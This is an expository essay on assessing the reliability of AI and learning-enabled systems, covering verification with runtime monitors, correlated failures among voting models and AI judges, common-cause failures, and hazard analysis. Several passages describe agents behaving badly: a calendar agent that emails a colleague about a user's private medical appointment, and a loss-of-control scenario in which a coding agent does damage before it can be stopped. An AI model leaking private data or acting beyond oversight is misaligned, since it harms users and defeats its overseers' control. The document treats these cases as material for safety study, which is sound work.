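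In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues tried to prove that an aircraft guided by a camera and a neural network stays safe. They treated the controller and the aircraft's motion as part 1, and the camera and network as part 2. They first confirmed that part 1 is safe if the network makes no mistakes. Then they allowed the network to make any mistake and had a computer work out the weakest assumption, the least demanding condition on the network's output that still keeps the aircraft safe.

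This condition permits many wrong estimates. When the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing further right, the network may estimate that it is near the line and pointing right, or that it is to the right and pointing straight. Either estimate makes the controller turn left, as it should. An ordinary accuracy test would count both as errors, so accuracy and safety are different requirements even for this one component.

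Păsăreanu and colleagues could not prove the second premise, that the network and camera always meet the condition, because the network is too complex and nobody has a mathematical model of every image a camera might take. They instead proposed a monitor that checks the network's estimates during operation and aborts if the estimates violate the condition. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so they gave it a stricter condition that refers only to the estimates.

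In the simplified model, the aircraft with the monitor never broke either limit. But the longer the aircraft taxied, the closer the probability of an abort came to 1, even with the more accurate of the two networks. The monitor therefore prevents unsafe failures at the expense of frequent interruptions. That may be acceptable when the aircraft can stop on an empty taxiway, but not when it is crossing a runway. The proof also depends on the simplified model, whose coarsest version divides the taxiway into only three bands.

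A related study accounts for the network's mistakes. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the network on 11,108 images and tabulated how often it mistook each position and direction for each of the others. The network placed the aircraft in the right band for 62% of the images and got the direction right for 70%. They then replaced the camera and network with these tables and calculated the probability that the aircraft would break a limit.

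A short calculation with their tables shows how errors in a part become failures of the whole. Suppose the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight. It turns right by mistake with probability 0.266, mainly because the network often reports that it is pointing left. It is now to the right of the line and pointing right. The network's estimates lead it to turn right again with probability 0.037, and this second turn breaks the 35-degree limit. The probability of both mistakes in a row is

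0.266 × 0.037 ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. Most errors do no lasting damage because the controller gets another image and corrects itself.

The multiplication assumes that, once the aircraft's position is fixed, the second mistake is independent of the first. But if low sun caused the first mistake, the sun will still be there a moment later. If that makes the second mistake ten times as likely, the answer is close to 10%. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their images must be representative and that conditions must not change over time, and they call relaxing these assumptions a challenging task for future research. The tables also can't rule out errors that never appeared in the data. The network never reported that the aircraft pointed right in the 2,101 images where it pointed left, but this shows only, with 95% confidence, that the true rate of this error is below about 0.14%.

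More recently, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure whether such assumptions hold in a new environment. The method uses a range for each error frequency instead of a single number and calculates the worst result within those ranges. It then needs data from the new environment to estimate the probability that the error frequencies there fall within the ranges. An engineer might learn, for example, that there is a 90% chance that a new airport fits the model and that, if it does, the aircraft completes at least 99% of its journeys safely. If the airport doesn't fit, there is no guarantee. In tests on two simulated tasks, a route with waypoints and a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, the method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones.

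Another approach is to prove what can be proved and test the rest. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a simplified emergency-braking system with three distance sensors. The radar maker guarantees accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser maker guarantees it if there is no rain or snow. The camera, which uses machine learning, has no guarantee. The system uses the middle of the three readings. When the radar and laser are both accurate, the middle reading is accurate too, whatever the camera reports, because it equals the radar or laser reading or lies between them. The engineers therefore don't need to test the distance estimate in those conditions.

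Suppose the proof covers the whole braking system on 80% of journeys. A thousand simulated journeys without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the engineers run all thousand on the remaining 20%, the limit for driving as a whole falls to 0.2 × 0.3%, or about 0.06%. Vin and colleagues report that their method gave stronger guarantees than testing the whole system with the same computing budget, both for the braking system and for a drone. When a component changes, engineers need to recheck only that component and the steps that depend on it. The result depends on the sensor makers' guarantees, which Vin and colleagues assume are correct.

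All these systems have a narrow job and a clear boundary between the learned part and the rest. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes extending assume-guarantee reasoning to machines that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. This approach relies on explicit interfaces between the neural network and the components that use its output. Such an interface is easy to define for the taxiing network, which outputs two numbers, but harder for a language model, because nobody has formally defined what makes a paragraph of text safe.

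### Structure functions and operating profiles

Where proof is out of reach, engineers can still calculate a probability. They need a structure function, a rule that states which combinations of component failures make the system fail. If the system needs every part, one failure is enough. If two parts back each other up, both must fail. If three parts vote and the majority wins, two must fail. For independent failure probabilities a, b and c, the probability that at least two of the three fail is

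ab + ac + bc − 2abc.

If three voters each fail independently 10% of the time, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if one voter never fails and the other two each fail 40% of the time, the majority is wrong 16% of the time, because the two bad voters can outvote the good one. The user would do better to ask the good one alone.

Capability evaluations have no structure function (a rule that gives the state of a system from the states of its parts), because capabilities aren't parts with known connections. A tester can propose such a rule, for example by listing the steps in an attack, but it then describes the tester's scenario and not the model.

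The calculation also has to take account of the operating profile. Engineers divide demands into classes of similar difficulty, find the system's failure probability in each class, and weight the results by how often each class occurs:

system failure probability = sum over classes of (share of demands × failure probability in that class).

Assessors have to apply the structure function within each class of demand before they average across classes. Suppose two cameras back each other up, and each independently fails on 20% of demands at night and never by day. If half of all demands come at night, each camera fails on 10% overall, and multiplying the two averages gives 1%. The correct figure is half of 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%, because both cameras fail only at night.

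The shares are estimated from records of use, so a cautious method gives each one a range. If m of M recorded demands belong to a class, its share is between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the number of imaginary extra records that stand for what the analyst doesn't know. With s = 2, a class with 2 of 10 recorded demands has a share between 17% and 33%. With 200 of 1,000, the range narrows to between 20.0% and 20.2%.

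### Three models and a vote

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, used these tools on an AI pipeline that looks up a chemical's official hazard statements, which are standard codes for dangers such as flammability. One agent finds the chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, another turns the page into images, and a third reads the codes from the images. Tunctürk and colleagues tested whether it would help to have three different models read the images and vote on each code. They ran the models on saved pages and counted an answer as correct only if its list of codes matched the official record exactly.

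Tunctürk and colleagues submitted each of nine substances ten times to each model. No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement. The other seven had two or more statements and formed the harder class, which the researchers assumed would make up 80% of demands in use. The table gives the failures in the harder class and the estimated failure probability over both classes.

| | Failures in the harder class | Failure probability, both classes |
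|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.0005 to 0.036 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 | 0.082 to 0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 0.339 to 0.377 |
| Vote, predicted from the three models | | 0.036 to 0.062 |
| Vote, measured | 1 of 70 | 0.012 to 0.050 |

The lower end of the prediction is easy to reproduce. GPT-5-mini never failed, so the vote goes wrong only if the other two models fail together. If they fail independently, this happens in 7/69 × 30/70, or about 4.3%, of the harder cases. Those cases are 80% of the total, so they contribute 0.035 to the overall failure rate, and adding the voter's own assumed failure rate of 0.001 gives 0.036. The upper ends are higher because the statistical method allows a range of assumptions about each model before any data are included. The ranges reflect only those assumptions and not the chance variation in the sample, so the real uncertainty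 is larger.

The predicted and measured ranges overlap, and the prediction is somewhat pessimistic. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the method, because both ranges come from the same runs. A real test would be to predict the failure rate on new substances. The calculation also implied that the two weaker models would fail together about three times, and they never did. This is only weak evidence that they fail together less often than independent models would, because the failures were clustered. All of Gemini's were on one substance, and all of Qwen's were on three others. If those substances had been picked at random, the two models would have failed on entirely different substances four times in seven.

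Voting reduced the damage from the weakest model. It corrected 36 of the 37 runs in which one model failed, but the best model alone did at least as well as the vote. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore advise designers to compare a voting system with its best member rather than its average one. Designers can do this only after testing has shown which member is best. A team that had picked Qwen because it could run on their own computers would have gained a great deal from the vote.

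The component that counts the votes can also fail, for example by misreading the format of an answer. If it fails with probability v, and a majority of the models fail with probability m, the probability of system failure is

v + (1 − v)m.

The voting system's failure rate cannot be lower than v, however good the models are. Tunctürk and colleagues call v the failure floor. At their assumed value of 0.001, v barely matters. At 0.05, the range for the voting system rises to between 0.083 and 0.108, close to that of Gemini alone, and at 0.10 the system is worse than Gemini. They did not measure v, so the benefit of voting remains uncertain until someone does. The same formula applies to a person who reviews the agents' disagreements, since the reviewer is another component that can make mistakes.

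The one vote that failed did so because of a design detail that the analysts had left out of the structure function. A server error left Gemini without an answer on one of the acetone runs. The voting rule then required the two remaining models to agree, and one of them omitted a code. The structure function covered only cases where all three models answered, so the vote could fail only if two answers were wrong. Here, one wrong answer and one missing answer were enough. The calculation handled the model errors themselves reasonably well.

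The study's greatest weakness is that it has only nine substances. Ten runs on the same page are not independent, because a model that misreads a page once will probably misread it again. GPT-5-mini had no failures in 70 runs in the harder class. If those runs were independent, they would show with 95% confidence that it fails less than about 4.2% of the time. Because they cover only seven substances, they show with the same confidence only that it fails on less than about 35% of such substances. When Tunctürk and colleagues repeated the analysis with each substance as one test, the range for GPT-5-mini widened to between 0.004 and 0.335, and the predicted range for the vote widened to between 0.048 and 0.407. These ranges are too wide to show whether voting is better or worse than the best model.

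The 80% share is also not based on any record of use. When Tunctürk and colleagues let the share vary from 65% to 95%, the predicted range for the vote widened from 0.026 to 0.038. Their classes would be hard to use in practice because they depend on how many hazard statements a substance has, which is what the pipeline is meant to determine. To sort real demands in advance, a user would need a feature that is already known, such as the size of the molecule. The nine substances include familiar ones such as ethanol and nicotine, so some of the models' answers may have come from training data rather than the text they were given, and results could be worse for less familiar chemicals.

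### What has to hold, and how to find out

Results about parts support a claim about the whole system only if all the conditions in this table hold. If one doesn't, the results may still help analysts find faults.

| Condition | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| The claim names a harm, a limit on how often it may happen, and a use. | A hazard analysis that links the harm to particular events in the system |
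| The structure function matches the real system, including what happens when a part is missing. | Tests in which engineers switch off or corrupt each part and check that the system responds as the rule predicts |
| Each part ensures what the next part assumes. | Written contracts, with a proof for ordinary code and tests or a monitor for learned parts |
| The tests resemble real demands. | Records of use, sorted into classes by features that are visible in advance |
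| There are enough different test cases. | A count of distinct cases, with repeated runs of one case grouped together |
| The calculation uses the right joint failure probabilities. | Runs in which all parts face the same demands and testers count how often they fail together |
| Voters, monitors and reviewers are reliable enough for their role. | Separate tests and failure records for each of them |
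| Parts behave in the system as they did alone. | A comparison of each part's results in isolation and in the assembled system |
| The parts have not changed since the tests. | Fixed model versions, and new tests after every update |
| The calculation predicts new results. | A forecast made in advance and compared with failures on fresh cases |

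## What happens to the calculation when components fail together?

Suppose two checkers review the same work, and each misses 10% of the errors in it. An error gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of errors get through. But if each checker catches everything the other misses, none get through, and if both miss the same errors, 10% do. Testing each checker separately would show a 10% miss rate in all three cases.

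To find the joint rate, someone has to know how much the failures overlap. Suppose both checkers fail in 90% of the cases where at least one fails. If x is the share of errors that both miss, at least one checker misses a share of 0.1 + 0.1 − x, so

x = 0.9 × (0.2 − x), which gives x ≈ 0.095.

The second checker then cuts the errors that get through from 10% to 9.5%, when the independent calculation promised 1%.

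The same overlap has the opposite effect on a system that needs both parts. If each part fails 10% of the time, the system fails 19% of the time when the parts are independent, but only 10.5% of the time when 90% of failures overlap. The system fails less often because the failures happen on fewer separate occasions.

| | Independent | 90% overlap | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts fail (a system with a backup fails) | 1% | 9.5% | 0% to 10% |
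| At least one part fails (a system that needs both fails) | 19% | 10.5% | 10% to 20% |

When parts tend to fail together, multiplying their success rates therefore underestimates how often a chain such as the maintenance assistant will work. Multiplying the failure rates of layered safeguards is a more dangerous mistake, because it underestimates how often they all fail at once, and people add safeguards to make that rare.

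### Common causes in hardware

A common-cause failure occurs when several components fail from one shared cause, as when a power cut stops two pressure gauges. Nuclear engineers worked on the problem early because reactors depend on backup equipment. Fleming's *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (1974) introduced what is now called the beta-factor model. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the first guideline on modelling common-cause failures came with a US reactor safety study in 1975.

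The model divides each part's failure probability Q into a share β, from causes that disable every part at once, and a remainder that is independent. For two parts that back each other up,

probability that both fail ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]².

If two pumps each fail on one demand in 1,000 and β is 10%, both fail on about one demand in 10,000, compared with one in a million if their failures were independent. A third pump hardly helps, because the term βQ stays the same however many pumps there are. With β at 10%, adding pumps can never make failure more than ten times less likely than with a single pump. For the two checkers with 90% overlap, β would be about 95%.

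In practice, a shared cause often disables only some of the parts, so engineers also use models that treat failures of two, three or more parts separately. NRC's *Handbook Vol. 1*, a risk-assessment guide from the US nuclear regulator, covers the beta-factor model and two of these alternatives. All three require records of how similar equipment has failed, which don't exist for a new pair of AI models.

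### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Two copies of a program contain the same bugs, so a second copy doesn't protect against them. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a majority vote decides the output. If the programs fail independently, a few mediocre ones can make a very reliable system. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310's slat and flap controls and Swedish railway signalling used paired programs.

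In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random cases. Twenty-three were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed.

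Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 cases, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post on software engineering evidence. Eight programs failed at once on two of the 1,255 cases.

The overlap was very uneven. In 126 of the 162 pairings of a Virginia program with a California one, the two never failed on the same case. But one California program failed on all 323 cases that a particular Virginia program failed on. If their failures had been independent, we would expect less than one shared failure for that pair. An average correlation across all pairs would therefore be a poor guide to any particular pair.

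About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. The programmer with the most experience of such systems made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment.

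Knight and Leveson concluded only that the independence assumption was false for this one small program, so a voting system may be less reliable than the theory predicts. They did not conclude that voting is useless, but supporters of the technique still attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it.

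### Hard cases are hard for everyone

An explanation was already available. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programmers who never communicate should still be expected to produce programs that fail together. Let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on a given input. For two programs picked at random,

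probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the answer we would get if the failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent. The two cameras that failed only at night show the same effect more strongly.

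Assuming that components fail independently can greatly overstate reliability when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a population of programs that fail on about two inputs in 10,000, with almost all inputs easy and a few somewhat hard. If the programs failed independently, a vote among five of them would improve reliability by more than five orders of magnitude, but in their model it improved by about two. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen programs instead of the five predicted by independence. They made up the distribution of difficulty because nobody had measured one, so the figures only illustrate the effect.

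Voting can even do harm, because adding voters makes a wrong answer more likely on inputs where most programs fail. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a single program chosen at random is wrong there 60% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 65% of the time, and a vote of five 68%.

A designer can try to make different inputs hard for different components. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), by Littlewood and Miller, extended the model to programs developed by different methods and found that using different methods lowers the chance of joint failure. If one sensor fails only at night and the other only in daylight, they never fail together, which is better than independence. Different methods help only if they change which inputs are hard, and using a different team or brand may not do that.

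### AI agents repeat the experiment

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, using five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they asked for, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million further cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Programs from different tools and in different languages often failed on the same cases.

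Most of the overlap came from the program's check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

When three programs voted, the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence in favor of the method. The average makes the benefit look more general than it was, because voting was very good at preventing failures from mistakes found in only one program but did little about a mistake that many programs shared. One bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of all the failures, and two good programs can easily outvote it. The other results are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs sharing one mistake and failing on the same 419 cases. A program picked at random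 would then have a 37.5% chance of containing the mistake, and a random trio would have a 31% chance of including at least two programs that contain it, in which case the vote would also fail.

### Language models choose the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found similar overlap among more than 350 models answering questions. On one set of multiple-choice results, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. If developers replace both of their checkers with better ones, each may therefore miss less while the overlap between their errors grows.

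Random choice is a weak baseline for measuring how often models fail together, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that accounts for how often each model is wrong and how often other models agree on a wrong answer to the same question. But when a user relies on one model to catch another's mistakes, a mistake they both make gets through whether it comes from a shared defect or a misleading question.

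Kim and colleagues studied AI judges, which are models that grade other models, by having each judge mark an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own, and the effect was stronger for models from the judge's own company. An evaluation that relies on such a judge without any human-checked answers will count some failures as successes.

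In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to correlated errors. These are probably part of the explanation, but a vote that includes weak models can be less accurate than the best model even when errors are independent.

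*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. For n forecasters with equally variable errors and correlation r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

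Averaging three forecasts reduces the variance by only 15% when the correlation is 0.77, and by 53% when it is 0.2. The comparison with people may exaggerate the difference, because some of this correlation is unavoidable. Three forecasters who all give an event a 20% chance will all be wrong in the same direction when it happens, even if they worked independently.

### Two copies of one model

These studies compare models that already differ. In August 2026, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the effect of sharing a model by varying whether two agents used the same one. They fixed their hypotheses and sample sizes in advance. In each of 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, one agent handed its work to another, and ordinary code scored the results. The first agent was always Mistral's mistral-small-24b. The second was the same model,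 a smaller Mistral model, or a Google model, with 6,000 tasks for each.

| Second agent | Both fail | Only first fails | Only second fails | Neither fails | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2,177 | 189 | 52 | 3,582 | 90.0% |
| Different model, same vendor | 2,289 | 66 | 757 | 2,888 | 73.6% |
| Different model, different vendor | 1,987 | 289 | 225 | 3,499 | 79.4% |

When at least one of two copies of the same model failed a task, both failed 90.0% of the time. For independent agents with the same failure rates, that figure would have been about 24%. Both copies failed on 36.3% of all tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected under independence. Failing together helped in this case because the handoff needed both agents to succeed. The pair succeeded on 59.7% of tasks, while multiplying the two success rates would have predicted only 38%.

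The smaller Mistral model is weaker and often failed alone, which lowers its overlap and makes it misleadingly appear that changing vendor makes shared failures more common. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also divided the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. The ratio was about 780 for two copies, 130 for different models from one vendor, and 110 for different vendors. Using a different model reduced the association by far more than chance could explain, but the further drop from also changing vendor could easily be chance. They chose this measure after seeing the data, though the one they had registered also showed less association with the Google model than with a second copy.

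The value of a backup depends on how often both agents fail. Using the Google model as the second agent reduced this only slightly, to 33.1% of tasks from 36.3% with a second copy of the first agent. With the smaller Mistral model, both agents failed on 38.2% of tasks. Its failures were less closely tied to the first agent's, but it failed much more often, so a different checker is useful only if it is also good enough at the job.

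When one agent hands work to another, the first agent's mistake can cause the second to fail, so these figures mix shared weaknesses with passed-along mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested agents that worked separately. Two copies of the model still both failed on 83% to 85% of the tasks where either failed, so passed-along mistakes cannot explain most of the effect.

The size of the effect may not carry over to other systems. The experiment tested two kinds of business task and only one replacement model from each vendor, and its agents failed far more often than a company would accept in a safeguard. In a smaller test with a stronger first agent, Grok 4.5, both agents failed on 33 of 1,901 tasks, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent. Here too, the first agent handed its work to the second, so some of those failures may have been passed from one to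 the other.

### What it costs to drop the assumption

The safest calculation assumes nothing about how failures coincide, but its result can be uninformative. If four parts each work on 75% of tasks, each might fail on a different quarter, so the guaranteed minimum share of tasks on which all four work is zero. The two checkers that each miss 10% of errors might miss the same ones, so the guaranteed limit on joint misses is also 10%, no better than with one checker.

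An analyst may prefer to fit a statistical model of the dependence to data on how often each part succeeds and how often each pair succeeds together. But these figures don't determine how often three parts all succeed. In an example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, three parts each succeed 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. A standard model puts the chance that all three succeed at 39.2%, but it could be as low as 33.0% with the same individual and pair rates.

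They simulated that worst case and used the standard model to calculate a lower limit that should have been correct 95% of the time. It was correct in 36% of trials with 250 tasks and in 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the margin of error around the wrong number. When the model's assumptions were true, the limit was correct about 95% of the time at every sample size. The simulation shows that data on single parts and pairs cannot reveal whether a system is like the worst case. It doesn't show how often real systems are.

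The remedy is to measure more of the joint behaviour. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran four copies of a model on 717 tasks and calculated the lowest rate at which all four could have succeeded on the same task, given the data and allowing for sampling error. This minimum was 0.2455 when they used results for single copies and pairs, and 0.4116 when they added results for groups of three. The actual rate was 0.5328.

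When all the parts have run on the same tasks, as they had here, counting how often the whole group succeeds is simpler and better. For these 717 tasks, a direct count gives a lower limit of about 0.50. The more elaborate method is for cases where engineers have tested parts in pairs or threes but have never run the complete system. Its calculation doubles in size with each added part, so it is easy for four agents but infeasible for fifty. Both limits apply only to the model versions and mix of tasks tested.

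Rare failures are hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a checker misses fewer than one error in 1,000, a tester must run it on about 3,000 errors and see no misses. If two such checkers fail independently, they jointly miss fewer than one error in a million, but showing this directly with the same confidence takes about three million errors with no joint miss. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the reliability that life-critical software requires, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

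Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers look for causes that could disable several parts together and change the design to remove those causes, rather than relying on chance to make their backups different. If two AI checkers approve a superseded procedure because they consult the same document store, a third model reading from that store will probably approve it too. Ordinary code that compares the procedure's date with the manufacturer's current list does not depend on the store and could catch the error.

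## How can a system be unsafe when every part passes its test?

Some accidents happen even though every part meets its own standard. This differs from two checkers missing the same error, where both have failed and testing them on that error would reveal it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary AI agent that manages a calendar with three software tools, which list events, change events and send email. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent notices the clash, moves the meeting and sends the colleague concerned an email that mentions the appointment. No attacker is involved, and all three tools do what they were built to do.

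### Safe apart, unsafe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models a system mathematically as a set of capabilities, plus rules for which capabilities make another one available. The closure is the set of everything the system can reach, found by starting with the capabilities it has, adding the result of every rule whose requirements are all present, and repeating until nothing new appears. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing on a list of forbidden results.

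The proof needs only three items and one rule:

u₁ and u₂ together → f, where f is forbidden.

An agent with only u₁ can't use the rule, so its closure is just u₁ and it is safe. The same is true of an agent with only u₂. If the two agents pool what they have, the rule applies and they reach f. In the calendar example, u₁ could be reading private entries, u₂ emailing colleagues, and f telling colleagues what the private entries contain.

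The result depends on some rules having several requirements that must be met together. If every rule had a single requirement, the combined system could reach only what some part could already reach on its own, and checking the parts would be enough. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, and that security researchers have studied for decades how someone can combine harmless permissions into a harmful one.

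A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe when any one member is removed. Here it is the pair u₁ and u₂. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities include at least one minimal unsafe set, so an operator with a complete list of these sets could check any new group against it. Compiling the list is hard because a danger may appear only in a particular pair, triple or larger combination. Twenty capabilities form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million combinations in total, and a triple can be unsafe even if every pair is safe. The list can also be very long. If a forbidden result takes ten steps and there are two ways to do each step, those twenty capabilities contain 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal unsafe sets.

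An operator who knows the rules can avoid most of this work for one fixed system, because calculating the closure of all its capabilities at once is quick. The list is more useful when agents are added or removed. An operator who doesn't know the rules has to discover them by testing, and may have to test each combination separately.

Spera also examined 900 records of AI agents using several tools, taken from two public collections. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed several capabilities jointly. This figure measures joint dependence, which can be harmless, as when a travel assistant must book both a flight and a hotel before it can offer a package deal. An automated rule identified the dependencies in one of the two collections, and Spera has not yet checked the result against data that other teams labelled.

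The theorem shows only that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. Spera concludes that an architecture that validates components one at a time has no formal guarantee of system-level safety. That is true if each check covers only whether an agent can reach a forbidden result alone, but a check can also include conditions on what other agents do. For example, an operator could approve the email agent on condition that no other agent passes it private entries. The dangerous combination would then break that condition, which is how assume-guarantee reasoning deals with the problem.

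A more serious limitation is that the method works only if someone has already listed the rules and the forbidden results. A designer who had written down that reading private entries and sending email can together disclose a secret would already have seen the danger. Also, in the theorem a capability is either present or absent, whereas a real agent might disclose a secret once in a thousand emails.

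Franco and Gershenson (2026) make a related argument in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, using an example with two agents. One agent only sends a number, and the other does something dangerous only when it receives that number. Each is safe alone, so which pairs are safe can't be determined from a list of individually approved agents.

### Accidents as failures of control

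*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) summarises a model of accidents that Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. In this model, safety emerges from the interactions among people, technology and their environment, and from the structures that control them. The model explains accidents by the lack of adequate constraints on those interactions, rather than starting from a broken part. The calendar agent lacked a constraint on what it could repeat from a private entry.

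*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this view to AI, and classes even benchmark scores for safety or alignment as component-level evidence. One of its cases is the Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliner. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The airliner's version differed in important ways, which pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed. Faulty sensor readings set off the crashes, so not every part worked. But the tanker's record couldn't show how the airliner's version and its pilots would behave together.

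Leveson and John Thomas developed a method of hazard analysis from the model, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, draw the boundary of the system, and identify the hazards that could lead to those losses.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller may be a person, a program or an organisation. It issues commands, receives feedback, and acts on its own picture of the situation, which may be wrong.
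3. For each command, ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, or to give it too early or too late.
4. Work out what could bring this about, such as missing feedback, and write a requirement that prevents it.

For the maintenance assistant, the loss is an injured technician and the hazard is an open pipe that is still under pressure. The engineering office controls the document store by issuing and withdrawing procedures, the assistant guides the technician by displaying them, and the technician controls the machine. In the third step, an analyst might ask what happens if the office withdraws a procedure too late. A technician opens the procedure at nine o'clock, the office replaces it at ten, and the technician reaches the pipe at eleven with the old page still on the screen. The search function returned the document that was current at nine, and an automatic date check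 then would have passed. The system has no way to tell the technician about the change. The analyst could therefore require the assistant to alert anyone who has a withdrawn procedure open.

Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to the calendar agent. They listed the people the agent affects and what each values. For example, the user values privacy, and meeting attendees value prompt notice of changes. They then turned each value into a loss and derived two requirements from the losses: emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell attendees about every change.

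A language model may not follow such requirements, so they were rewritten as rules that separate software could enforce each time the agent uses a tool. An event's private details must not be emailed to anyone outside it, and every attendee must be emailed after each change. The software refers doubtful cases to the user. In a formal model of the agent, an automated search quickly found leaks when there were no rules. With the rules, it found none in any sequence of actions up to a set length, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. The proof covers a small model, not a working product, and it depends on private information being labeled correctly.

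Critics can object that STPA produces scenarios without probabilities. System-level assurance needs evidence that, for example, technicians will follow a superseded procedure on fewer than one job in 100,000, and a list of ways they might do so can't provide it. A team with fifty scenarios also can't use the list to decide which one to fix first.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a hypothetical coding agent inside an AI company. In one scenario, the safety team orders the agent to stop only after it has done the damage, because the warning was delayed or the decision took too long. The researchers deliberately do not rank their hazards, because they think made-up numbers would be worse than none. Estimates from public information, they write, "would give a false impression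 of quantitative grounding". The historical record contains no catastrophic loss of control from which to estimate a frequency, and there is no established way to break one down into steps and give each a probability. They also concede that different analysts would produce different lists of hazards.

This reply is convincing for catastrophes that have never happened, but an operator can count ordinary failures, such as how often a withdrawn procedure is still open on somebody's screen. Nobody had a reason to count that before the analysis. STPA is therefore useful for deciding what to measure, but neither the analysis nor the measurements prove that the list is complete.

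The work is also slow. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) identifies cost, not lack of value, as the limit on this kind of analysis, and describes a tool that uses language models to help with it. Applying STPA to the tool revealed hazards in the tool itself, such as emailing a report that has unresolved errors.

### One agent against nine

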